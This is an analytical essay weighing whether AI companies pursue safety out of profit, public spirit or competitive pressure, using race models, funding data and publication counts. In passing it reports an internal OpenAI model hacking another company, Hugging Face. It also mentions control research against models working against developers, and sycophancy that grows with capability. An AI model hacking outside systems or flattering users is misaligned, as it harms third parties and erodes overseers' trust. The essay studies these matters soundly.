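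The dates are consistent with a race to the top, but Anthropic wasn't the only influence. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had helped develop the idea of safety frameworks and was urging other companies to adopt them. The British government also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. OpenAI and Google might have written frameworks to satisfy ministers even without Anthropic.

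Research methods spread too. In October 2023 Anthropic described a way of splitting a model's internal activity into parts that are easier to interpret. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind applied versions of it to their own companies' models in 2024, though other researchers had published a similar method at about the same time as Anthropic. Training models on people's ratings of their answers became much more widespread, because it turned language models into usable chatbots. People in AI safety still argue over whether that was safety research. Anthropic says it was, and that showing how alignment makes a model more valuable may encourage other developers to invest in it.

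Rivals didn't copy Anthropic's decision to keep a finished model off the market. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while Anthropic was still holding Claude back. The race-to-the-top argument itself gives reason to expect this. A careful company puts pressure on its rivals by showing that they can be careful and still compete, and a practice that loses it a large share of the market shows the opposite. The race to the top should therefore spread cheap safeguards much better than expensive ones, and a company interested only in profit might have adopted many of the cheap ones anyway.

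Rivals can also influence the careful company. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* reports that Anthropic changed its commitment and said it would race its rivals rather than delay risky AI.

### Spending on society's resilience

The view has stronger support when a company pays for protection that its customers would never buy. The largest promise of this kind came from OpenAI in October 2025, when it reorganised its business and renamed its nonprofit parent the OpenAI Foundation. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor (2025), who chairs the boards of both the company and the Foundation, announced that the Foundation would initially focus on a $25 billion commitment to health and "technical solutions to AI resilience". He compared the second cause to the cybersecurity industry that developed to protect banks, hospitals and power grids from the dangers of the internet. He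 didn't say how much of the money would go to each cause.

Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the resilience programme. His *Resilience in the age of AI*, published around the start of June 2026, compares AI with fire and electricity. Electric wiring killed workers and bystanders in the 1880s and became safe only after people added insulation, circuit breakers, independent testing laboratories and a national code. He writes that the early OpenAI team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, and that the Foundation now considers alignment only one part of the problem.

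The programme has four areas. Work on biological threats includes detecting outbreaks early, cleaning indoor air and developing protective equipment. Work on cybersecurity will concentrate on important organisations that can't afford the newest defences. The other two areas are the safety of AI models, including independent testing, and the effects of AI on young people.

Cleaner indoor air would protect people who have never used ChatGPT, and it's hard to see how it would sell subscriptions. Independent research on young people could even hurt OpenAI if it found that chatbots harm them. A profit-seeking company would normally neglect such benefits to outsiders.

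The amounts are harder to judge. In March 2026, Taylor said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion across all its programmes over the following year. By June, according to Zaremba, it was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants and would announce them soon. In August the Foundation described itself as "well on our way" to the $1 billion, with a team that was still small. On 1 October, Zaremba's essay was still the latest resilience news on its website. The Foundation announced its health funding faster, starting with a first $100 million of life-science grants in April. In September, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced over $125 million more in *Public Data for Health* and described individual projects.

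*OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (理财随手记, 2026) reports that the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants in the first eight months of 2026 and had paid out several hundred million dollars. This is weak evidence, because the article is from a Chinese finance column that discloses that AI wrote it from public information. It also doesn't separate resilience from the other programmes. The $130 million remains the best guide to the size of the resilience work, and is about half of one per cent of the $25 billion commitment.

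It is even smaller compared with the Foundation's wealth. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation held that much at the end of 2025 and made about $41 million in grants during the year. Almost all of the $41 million went to American community groups, in gifts that the head of another foundation called "an embarrassingly small amount", according to the grants website Granted AI. Catherine Bracy, who founded the advocacy group TechEquity, called the whole Foundation "a glorified corporate social responsibility program". But the Foundation's wealth is mostly in shares that it can't easily sell, and it was still hiring people to run its programmes, so a slow first year doesn't show that the promise was empty.

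Even if the Foundation spends all $25 billion, it is unclear what that would reveal about the company's motive. The money comes from the Foundation's shares, so a grant for air filters does not reduce the company's budget for its next model. A generous promise was also useful to OpenAI at the time, since it announced the commitment on the day it completed a restructuring that it had discussed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware for nearly a year.

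OpenAI also runs its own resilience projects, which are closer to its business. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, announced in September 2026, commits $1 billion to helping essential services defend themselves against cyberattacks, largely through subsidised access to OpenAI's cybersecurity products, with training and support. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes another OpenAI programme, which gives approved developers and US government partners access to the company's biology model. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together pledged up to £200 million to a new British biosecurity laboratory, but Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, notes that they will provide credits and model access rather than cash.

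Gifts of this sort cost the giver less than the headline figure. Suppose OpenAI spends $30,000 to give a water company software with a list price of $100,000, which the company would never have bought. OpenAI loses no sale, so the gift costs it only $30,000. If the water company likes the software and starts paying for it two years later, the gift may prove to be cheap marketing. The water supply is still better protected, so the project does serve resilience, but it is weak evidence of why OpenAI chose it. The company's grants to 14 independent policy projects are slightly better evidence, because OpenAI says they support people who will test and challenge its own proposals.

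### When a belief is convenient

It is easy to say that one cares about humanity, and self-interest can shape even the sincere beliefs of researchers as well as founders. A researcher may believe that the world is safer with her at a leading AI company. If she is wrong, she ought to give up her salary, her shares, a fascinating job and most of her friends at work. Even if she never lies, she will probably examine the arguments against her belief more strictly than the arguments for it.

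The case for competing is also easy to keep believing, because it leads to the same conclusion in almost any situation. By this reasoning, a company that falls behind must catch up to keep access to the models it needs for research, and one that pulls ahead must stay there to set an example. If its models seem safe, it may as well sell them, and if they seem dangerous, it matters more that a careful company leads.

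Anthropic wrote that it would change course if the evidence showed that nobody could make advanced AI safe. Its job would then be to sound the alarm and help stop others from building it. The company said it should assume this might be true until it had enough evidence to the contrary. But it also warned that the signs could be sudden and hard to spot. The people watching for them would also lose a great deal if they found them. Anthropic acknowledged a related problem when it wrote that working on AI might have biased its expectation of rapid progress.

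Some critics think that most safety research could be done with models somewhat weaker than the best. Anthropic's leaders said something similar in the company's early years, when they talked about staying reasonably close to the state of the art without racing ahead. But by 2024 the company was presenting Claude 3 Opus as better than its rivals' models on most standard tests. As the business grew, its leaders came to think that safety required more capable models. That is what one would expect if commercial success had influenced their view, but the research may also have become more demanding.

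Critics also object that the companies helped to create the race they say they can't avoid. A reader who replied to *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* on a forum accepted that the money had to come from somewhere, but thought the result looked like an accelerated race. The reader guessed that the race felt out of Anthropic's control to people inside the company, and wanted slowing it down to be a top priority. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. He argues that they stalled regulation for years instead. This objection is strong against any company that cites its rivals as a reason to hurry while lobbying against rules that would slow everyone down, but weaker against a company that supports such rules.

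Defenders answer that the founders held these beliefs before they could profit from them. This is convincing for Legg, since writing a thesis on superintelligence was unlikely to make anyone rich in 2007. It is less convincing for OpenAI. Around the time of its founding, Altman joked that AI would probably end the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies", so he had clearly noticed the commercial possibilities. The argument is weakest for Anthropic, because its early investors mostly invested out of fear of AI, and saying they shared that fear was a good way for the founders to raise $580 million. The founders could still have been sincere, and leaving OpenAI was a risk, but the timing doesn't prove their sincerity. We also can't infer much from the founders' early beliefs about the thousands of people who joined these companies after the money arrived.

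Researchers can also have motives that their employers lack. Astral Codex Ten judged that the companies' safety teams did good work and were not just for show. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who disputed Critch's low score for robustness, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026 while openly doubting the industry. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, but he joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion. He also said that he owned no shares in the company.

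Christiano's critics replied that such jobs compromise good motives. One of them, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, wrote that the connection had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the critic, "to behave in low-integrity ways". Christiano confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement after his earlier employment there. By one commenter's account, the agreement barred former staff from disparaging the company, and he hadn't discussed it publicly before. Such an agreement can make it harder for researchers to warn the public, even if they want to.

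A convenient belief can still be true. A surgeon who earns more by operating may be right that the patient needs an operation, and the patient can check by getting a second opinion, without studying the surgeon's character. Christiano similarly wants the rest of the world to judge OpenAI, and every other AI developer, by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

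## The view that competition decides, whatever the companies want

Some people think that the motives of AI companies matter much less than the competition between them. Suppose the head of a company wants six more months to test a model. If a rival releases a similar model next month, the rival signs up the customers, and their money pays for its next model. The cautious company has a well-tested product that fewer people use, and its board may look for a new head who moves faster. People who hold this view can believe that the founders of AI companies meant what they said about safety and still expect their sincerity to make little difference.

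They also disagree with the commercial view that competition rewards companies for taking care. They think competition punishes careful companies, at least where customers don't notice the danger.

### How a race takes money from safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race among firms to build AGI. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which slows it down but lowers the chance that its AGI causes "doom", a catastrophe that hits everyone. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

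A simplified version with invented figures shows why. Let all the firms have equal budgets, and let each spend a share *x* of its budget on speed and the rest on safety. A firm's chance of being first equals its share of the industry's total spending on speed. If it is first, the chance that its system causes a disaster is *x*. A safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, while a disaster costs every firm 100, whoever caused it. With *n* firms, none of them can gain by changing its own split once

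x = (n − 1)/(3n − 1).

Each firm then builds a safe AGI first with probability (1 − x)/n and suffers a disaster with probability x, so its expected gain is 100(1 − x)/n − 100x.

| Number of firms | Share spent on speed, and chance of disaster | Expected gain of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | +20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 29% | −14 |
| 10 | 31% | −24 |

A firm with many rivals will probably not be first, so its caution will probably not determine whether the world gets a safe system. If it speeds up, it raises its chance of winning and lowers every rival's. A firm with no rivals could be as slow and careful as it liked, because delay carries no penalty in this version.

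With five firms, each expects to lose 14 and would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if one dropped out while the other four carried on, it would expect to lose 29, because any disaster would still hit it and it would have given up its chance of the prize. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical market size above which firms race in this way, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

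This view would explain how an executive can warn that AI might kill everyone and still spend billions of dollars building it without being a hypocrite. But an executive who only wanted the rewards of winning could say and do the same things.

### Why a promise can slow a rival

With two firms in the simplified version, each spends 20% on speed and expects to gain 20. If both cut to 10%, each expects to gain 35. But if only one cuts, it expects to gain just 13, while the firm that stays at 20% expects to gain 37. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both cooperated than if neither did.

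Suppose one firm commits irreversibly to spending only 10% on speed, perhaps by giving an outside auditor control over its computing budget. Its rival's best response is to cut its own speed spending from 20% to about 15.5%. The rival needs less speed to stay ahead, and because it is now more likely to build the first AGI, its own carelessness is a bigger danger to it. The chance of disaster falls from 20% to 13%. The committed firm expects to gain 22 instead of 20, so even a selfish firm might make the commitment.

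An announcement would not have the same effect. Once the rival has slowed down, the first firm could raise its expected gain from 22 to 27 by going back up to 18%. The rival can work this out, so it will ignore a promise that the firm could quietly break. A company can rewrite its own safety framework, so on this view such frameworks should do little to slow anyone else. Firms also have a reason to wait for somebody else to go first, because the rival's expected gain rises to 38, far more than the gain of the firm that bound itself.

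Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that credible commitments can make the race safer and leave every firm better off. The other remedies they consider are mostly outside a company's control. Mergers can help by reducing the number of firms in the race. A government project that put safety first could encourage private firms to be more careful. Limits on computing power and other resources are harder to judge, because when there are few firms, giving each one more resources may leave more for safety.

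### When the assumptions fail

The race model assumes that being first is worth far more than being second, which may be true of AGI but isn't true of most products. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms release AI whose safety is uncertain. They find that a first-mover advantage can cause a race to the bottom, especially if the firms' technologies are similar. But a firm may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiments. A company that plans to sell a medical chatbot, for instance, might let a competitor face the first lawsuits. Competition would then make companies release AI more slowly than if they were maximising their joint profit.

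The race model also assumes that spending on safety slows a firm down. In Tsoy's model of the travel agencies, where accidents cost a firm money, competition led firms to spend more on safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* likewise accepts that fierce competition should lead firms to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident. But it argues that companies neglect rare catastrophes, and cites a growing number of reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. The race model is therefore a better guide to research on such catastrophes than to safety spending as a whole.

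The outcome also depends on whether firms can watch each other and change course. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that care only about profit and can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. Safety research advances at its own steady rate. There is no risk of disaster as long as safety research can handle the leading firm's AI. Once the AI is more capable than that, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk stays the same or rises as the AI gets further ahead of safety research.

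In an invented example, profits grow by 20% a year if both firms race. If both slow to the pace of safety research, which is 40% of top speed, profits grow by 8%, or 12 percentage points less. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, both firms can keep holding back only if racing carries at least about a 12% risk of disaster each year. Just above that level, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. If the risk is high enough, it no longer makes sense for both to race.

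So even profit-seeking firms can restrain themselves, but the danger may have to be very large first. In this example, Christiano's estimate of a 4% risk over the next year would not be enough. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about society's losses would find it easier to hold back, so motives can matter even in a race.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can build a better model in private, it can gain a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. Bengio and colleagues report that leading companies already have internal systems more capable than the ones they offer the public.

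*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and finds a "suicide region", where firms invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by it. Even the threat of extinction doesn't restrain them there, although well-designed legal liability could. The difference from Fudenberg and Koh's result probably depends largely on whether a firm that falls behind can recover. A firm has time to see whether its rival is cooperating if it can catch up later, but not if one lead decides the race.

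The essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* disputes the common argument that "we" have to build AGI because "they" will build it otherwise. That argument depends on what a firm would do if its rival stopped. In the simplified race above, the firm would carry on, because the prize would be easier to win. But if AGI were so dangerous that even a firm building it alone expected to end up worse off, the firm would race only because it expected its rival to. It would then stop if it had good evidence that its rival had stopped.

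### Costs that fall on other people

In the race model, a disaster hurts the company that causes it, but in practice the harm often falls on others. Bengio and colleagues add that competition makes this market failure worse, because a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival.

A company would adopt the $10,000 safeguard from the earlier example if it valued a dollar of harm to strangers at more than 12 cents. If the safeguard also delays the product and the company loses $20,000 in profit to a rival, it would have to value that dollar at more than 52 cents. And if the rival serves the lost customers without any safeguard, some of the harm happens anyway. If that reduces the benefit to other people from $50,000 to $30,000, the threshold rises to about 87 cents. A company that cares moderately about strangers might adopt the safeguard if it had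 the market to itself and drop it once it had a competitor.

The law could correct this by making companies pay for the harm they cause, but Bengio and colleagues doubt that existing liability rules will reliably do this. When a chatbot gives dangerous advice, the fault may lie with the company that trained the model, the one that built the chatbot, the business that put it on its website or the person who used it. Victims can also get little information about how a developer managed its risks. Governments face a similar problem among themselves, since a country may hesitate to impose rules that could slow its developers if it thinks other countries won't do the same.

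The effect of a company's safety work also depends on how others respond to it. Some people in AI safety think that visible failures lead to more safety work. In July 2026, the public learned that an internal OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The blogger Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI in particular might need to stop and solve severe alignment problems. Incidents like this give companies a stronger commercial reason to spend on safety and make governments more likely to act. If researchers prevent the small failures that people would have noticed, they also remove some of that pressure, and overall safety may end up roughly where it would have been without them.

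The argument doesn't apply to all safety work. Companies might not otherwise pay for more ambitious alignment research or research on how to verify a treaty, and this work doesn't make warning signs less visible. The argument also assumes that companies and governments will respond sensibly to warnings. It fails if AI becomes so capable that nobody can recover from the first serious failure. Preventing a small failure also still helps the people it would have hurt.

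### Calls for common limits

If competition is the problem, a company that wants to be careful should ask for rules that bind its rivals too, and several have done so. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among the signers, and Willison later gave the number of signers as 1,324. The petition says that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

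OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition. Leo Gao, a signer at OpenAI, made almost exactly the competition argument, saying that the companies have to slow down together because "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) interpreted the petition the same way. Competition law restricts what rivals may agree on, and Geoff Penington, another signer at OpenAI, mentioned antitrust as one of the difficulties. Some lawmakers want the companies to try to coordinate anyway. In a New York State Assembly statement (September 2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws said that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

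OpenAI's leaders made a more specific proposal on 30 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman argue that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and they say OpenAI's own pause in training that September hurt its competitive position.

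The companies don't want to end competition. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* credits competition with driving progress and helping to "prevent a concentration of power". Such concentration is a reasonable worry about mergers, which the race model would favour in some circumstances.

The proposed measure is *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested this measure and published the company's own scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

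In Anthropic's reply of 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's figures for pretraining loss, another way of expressing perplexity, and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It is measured before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns skills such as solving science problems and writing code, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. He also argued that companies could game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. People who think competition decides would expect companies to respond this way, by putting more effort into whatever a limit doesn't cover.

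### Public spirit or self-interest

The obvious explanation for these calls is public spirit, with people who understand the technology asking governments for help because they fear what it could do to everyone. Pachocki's decision to publish fits this explanation, since it gave useful information to OpenAI's rivals. So do the signatures of employees who own shares in their companies, because a slowdown could make those shares less valuable. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at multi-trillion-dollar valuations and faced pressure to justify them with better and better models.

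Self-interest explains the same calls nearly as well. In the two-firm example, a binding limit of 10% raises each firm's expected gain from 20 to 35, so a firm that cared only about its own profit would sign. Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School that companies may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. Employees would also be among the victims of a catastrophe, so they could want limits for their own survival rather than out of public spirit.

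A less flattering form of self-interest is the wish to keep competitors out. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. David Sacks similarly accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture." A leading company might welcome a limit it has nearly reached, because the limit would stop others from overtaking it.

Supporting a common limit in principle is therefore weak evidence of motive, and so far it has required little of the companies. The petition calls for preparation. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies keep to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

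The terms of an actual agreement would be better evidence of a company's motives. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when restraint works, a leader that has gone too far beyond what is safe stops, while the follower keeps racing and may catch up. A leading company that accepted such terms would be giving up part of its lead. It might still accept them out of self-interest if it thought the danger was great enough, but its aim couldn't be to hold back rivals. If it supported only limits that left its lead intact, it would be harder to believe that it was acting out of public spirit.

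### Companies in the same race behave differently

If competition decided everything, competing AI companies should act alike, and they don't. Mowshowitz's post on the petition includes a rough count of signatures by company. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the evening of 28 July, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind unit. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, was conspicuously missing. The count took employee numbers from LinkedIn, and signing a petition is easy, so the figures are weak evidence of what the companies would do under pressure. But it is hard to attribute a fivefold difference between Anthropic and Google to competition that both face.

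A costlier difference came in 2022, when Anthropic kept a finished model off the market and OpenAI released ChatGPT. Companies have also disagreed about policy. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign an open letter about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic published its own position three days later, warning of cyberattacks and biological attacks. Anthropic's stance could reflect a different view of the danger, but open-weight models also compete with its products.

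Defenders of the competition view can answer that the companies are in different positions. One is ahead and another behind, or one sells to businesses and another makes its money from advertising. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader and the follower behave quite differently even though they want the same thing. This is a fair reply, but if any difference in behaviour can be explained by a difference in position, the view no longer predicts much.

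A weaker version of the view is easier to defend: competition limits how much a company can sacrifice for safety, but its leaders and staff can make different choices within that limit. The limit is probably loose for inexpensive measures, such as publishing test results, and much tighter for a delay of many months. The stronger claim, that motives make no difference, would be wrong if one company repeatedly made large sacrifices that rivals in a similar position refused to make.

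The three views lead to different expectations about what companies do:

| | Safety pays | A wish for resilience | Competition decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research topics | Mostly failures that customers notice | Also rare dangers and harm to outsiders | Mostly work that doesn't slow releases |
| Fate of safety teams | Teams that help sales grow, and others shrink | Teams keep their influence even when they delay products | Teams lose influence when rivals get close, even if leaders value them |
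| Costly decisions | Companies accept a cost when they expect to earn it back | Companies sometimes accept a loss they don't expect to recover | Companies rarely accept a large loss alone, but may do so together |
| Outside rewards | Safety spending rises and falls with them | Some safety work continues without them | They work if they outweigh the gain from being first, or if rules bind every rival |

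## Which safety problems company researchers work on

If companies pay for safety research because it helps sell their products, their researchers should publish most on problems whose solutions improve those products. Two groups have counted company papers by topic. The topics with the most papers mostly fit this expectation, but some commercially useful topics have hardly any.

### Eighty papers from three companies

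*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It includes only research that could help prevent large-scale accidents or misuse, so it leaves out, for example, methods for removing a private person's data from a model.

They sorted 80 papers into nine approaches and listed two more on which they found none. For each approach they judged whether the research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. The last of these is closest to the question here:

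| Approach | Papers | Would it make products more useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Yes, greatly and soon |
| Interpretability | 19 | Indirectly |
| Robustness | 10 | Yes, by opening up high-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Somewhat |
| Power-seeking | 3 | No, it may limit them |
| Honesty | 3 | Yes, greatly |
| Safety by design | 2 | Not soon |
| Unlearning | 2 | Only by making wider use safe |
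| Model organisms | 1 | Hardly |
| Safety among several AI systems | 0 | Yes, as agents spread |
| Control | 0 | Only by making wider use safe |

Unlearning removes dangerous knowledge from a model, such as how to design a biological weapon. A model organism is a simple AI system that researchers build to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour, as biologists study disease in mice. Control limits the damage a model could do even if it were working against its developer. Safety by design is the search for kinds of AI that would be safer from the start than today's.

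The 31 papers on human feedback fit the commercial view well. A model trained on people's ratings learns to work out what a user wants instead of only continuing the text, which makes it far more helpful. But human feedback research also includes methods that weren't ready for any product, such as debate between two copies of a model. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour methods that would pay off soon, though they didn't count those methods separately from the rest. Robustness research also fits the commercial view, because customers won't buy a surgical robot that fails on an unusual patient.

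Other topics fit less well. Honest AI would be extremely valuable to companies, yet only three papers covered it. None covered safety among several AI systems, although businesses will want agents that can work together. Interpretability came second, with 19 papers, even though most customers wouldn't notice progress. It helps with hiring, because technical experts can recognise good interpretability work. Critch had also forecast that companies would take it up once their poor understanding of their own systems delayed products. But Anthropic wrote roughly two thirds of the interpretability papers, so Delaney and colleagues suggested that this work might reflect that company's history and values more than any general incentive.

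Some of the gaps come from the search method. Apart from papers on the companies' own websites, the search found only those with certain safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the three companies. For example, it missed DeepMind researchers' work on Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation among AI systems.

The judgements about incentives are weaker evidence than the counts. The same three people made both, and they left out the values of staff and leaders because they couldn't tell how values would affect the choice of topic. Their study can therefore show where research and incentives coincide, but not how much of the research the incentives caused.

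### Five companies and six universities

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) added a comparison with universities and included research on products already in use. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). They used an OpenAI model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight topics. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, the company got credit for half a paper.

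On that basis, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', so companies weren't neglecting the subject as a whole. Their research on alignment and on testing models grew quickly. Their research on ethics and bias shrank, and Strauss and colleagues concluded that only academics were still giving it attention. Companies gave low priority throughout to policy and the effects of products in use. Company research on agent safety was "notably absent", despite a boom in the use of agents.

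Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with particular risks and sensitive uses. They found such words in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The universities published more than twice as many papers overall, so the rate per 1,000 generative AI papers gives a fairer comparison:

| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Universities, per 1,000 | Companies, per 1,000 |
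|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statements and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Flattery, persuasion and addiction | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Companies published on false statements and coding errors at twice the rate of universities, but on misinformation at only about a third of the universities' rate. This fits the commercial view, because a lawyer notices when a chatbot invents a court case, whereas misinformation mostly harms people other than the customer who produced it. The results for medicine and finance fit less well, since hospitals and banks are valuable customers and companies would have a commercial reason to study their problems. However, the number of company papers is small, and a paper that mentions finance in its abstract is counted as a finance paper even if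 it has nothing to do with safety.

Strauss and colleagues found no papers from either companies or universities on the risk that people become addicted to chatbots or form relationships with them. The companies' interest in keeping users engaged wouldn't explain the gap at universities, which don't earn money from engagement. Part of the reason may be that only the companies have full records of how people use their chatbots.

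### How the whole field divides its attention

Companies' research choices are more informative if they differ from those of the wider field. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% of the papers to 6.4% over that period. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training made up 72% of the 2,182 safety papers. Control, scheming, biological risk and tests for dangerous abilities made up 1.3%, or 28 papers in total.

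Silva doesn't separate company papers from university papers, so these figures can't show how companies' priorities have changed since 2024. They do provide a base rate for the whole field, which can be compared with the three-company count, where human feedback, interpretability and robustness made up 75% of the papers. The categories don't match exactly, but if the whole field concentrates on much the same topics, a company's focus on them is weak evidence that it cares only about profit.

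However, universities may be following the companies. Strauss and colleagues found that other researchers cited the safety work of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind far more than the work of any of the six universities. A doctoral student who wants people to read her work has good reason to build on a method that Anthropic just published.

Companies diverged more clearly from other researchers on ethics. In Silva's count, ethics stayed between 5% and 7% of all papers, although its share at the main technical conferences fell. Its decline at companies therefore probably wasn't just due to a general loss of interest among researchers.

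### When a safety score measures capability

Some research labelled "safety" mostly makes models more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated this for benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on a dozen tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They weighted the tests so that the score captured as much of the variation between models as possible, about 71%. They then measured how closely the models' ranking on this score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

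The measure is Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them differ by one place, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. A value of 100% means that the two orders are identical, and −100% means that the most capable model is the least safe, and so on down the list.

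For comparison, scores on the mathematics parts of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests, have a correlation of 81.5%. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. Their results include:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral rules | 82.2% |
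| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats different groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

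QuALITY may look out of place, but researchers have used it to study how people could supervise AI that knows more than they do.

Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. A company can raise its score on these by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting one part of a bias test as a safety measure. That part has a 76.8% correlation with capability, and the test's creators had included it only as a question-answering comparison.

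They suggest public relations as one cause, which is close to the charge of ethics washing. They also mention researchers' wish to win grants and a habit of treating anything by a well-known safety researcher as safety work. That habit could also inflate the publication counts.

The benchmarks at the bottom of the table matter more for judging motive. In this sample, more capable models flattered users more and knew more that could help someone build weapons. Ordinary progress won't solve such problems, so somebody has to work on them deliberately. But a company could still profit from that work. For example, more capable models were no better at resisting attempts to trick them, and a bank doesn't want strangers to trick its chatbot into insulting customers. The correlation shows whether a problem tends to shrink as models improve, not whether a company could profit by solving it.

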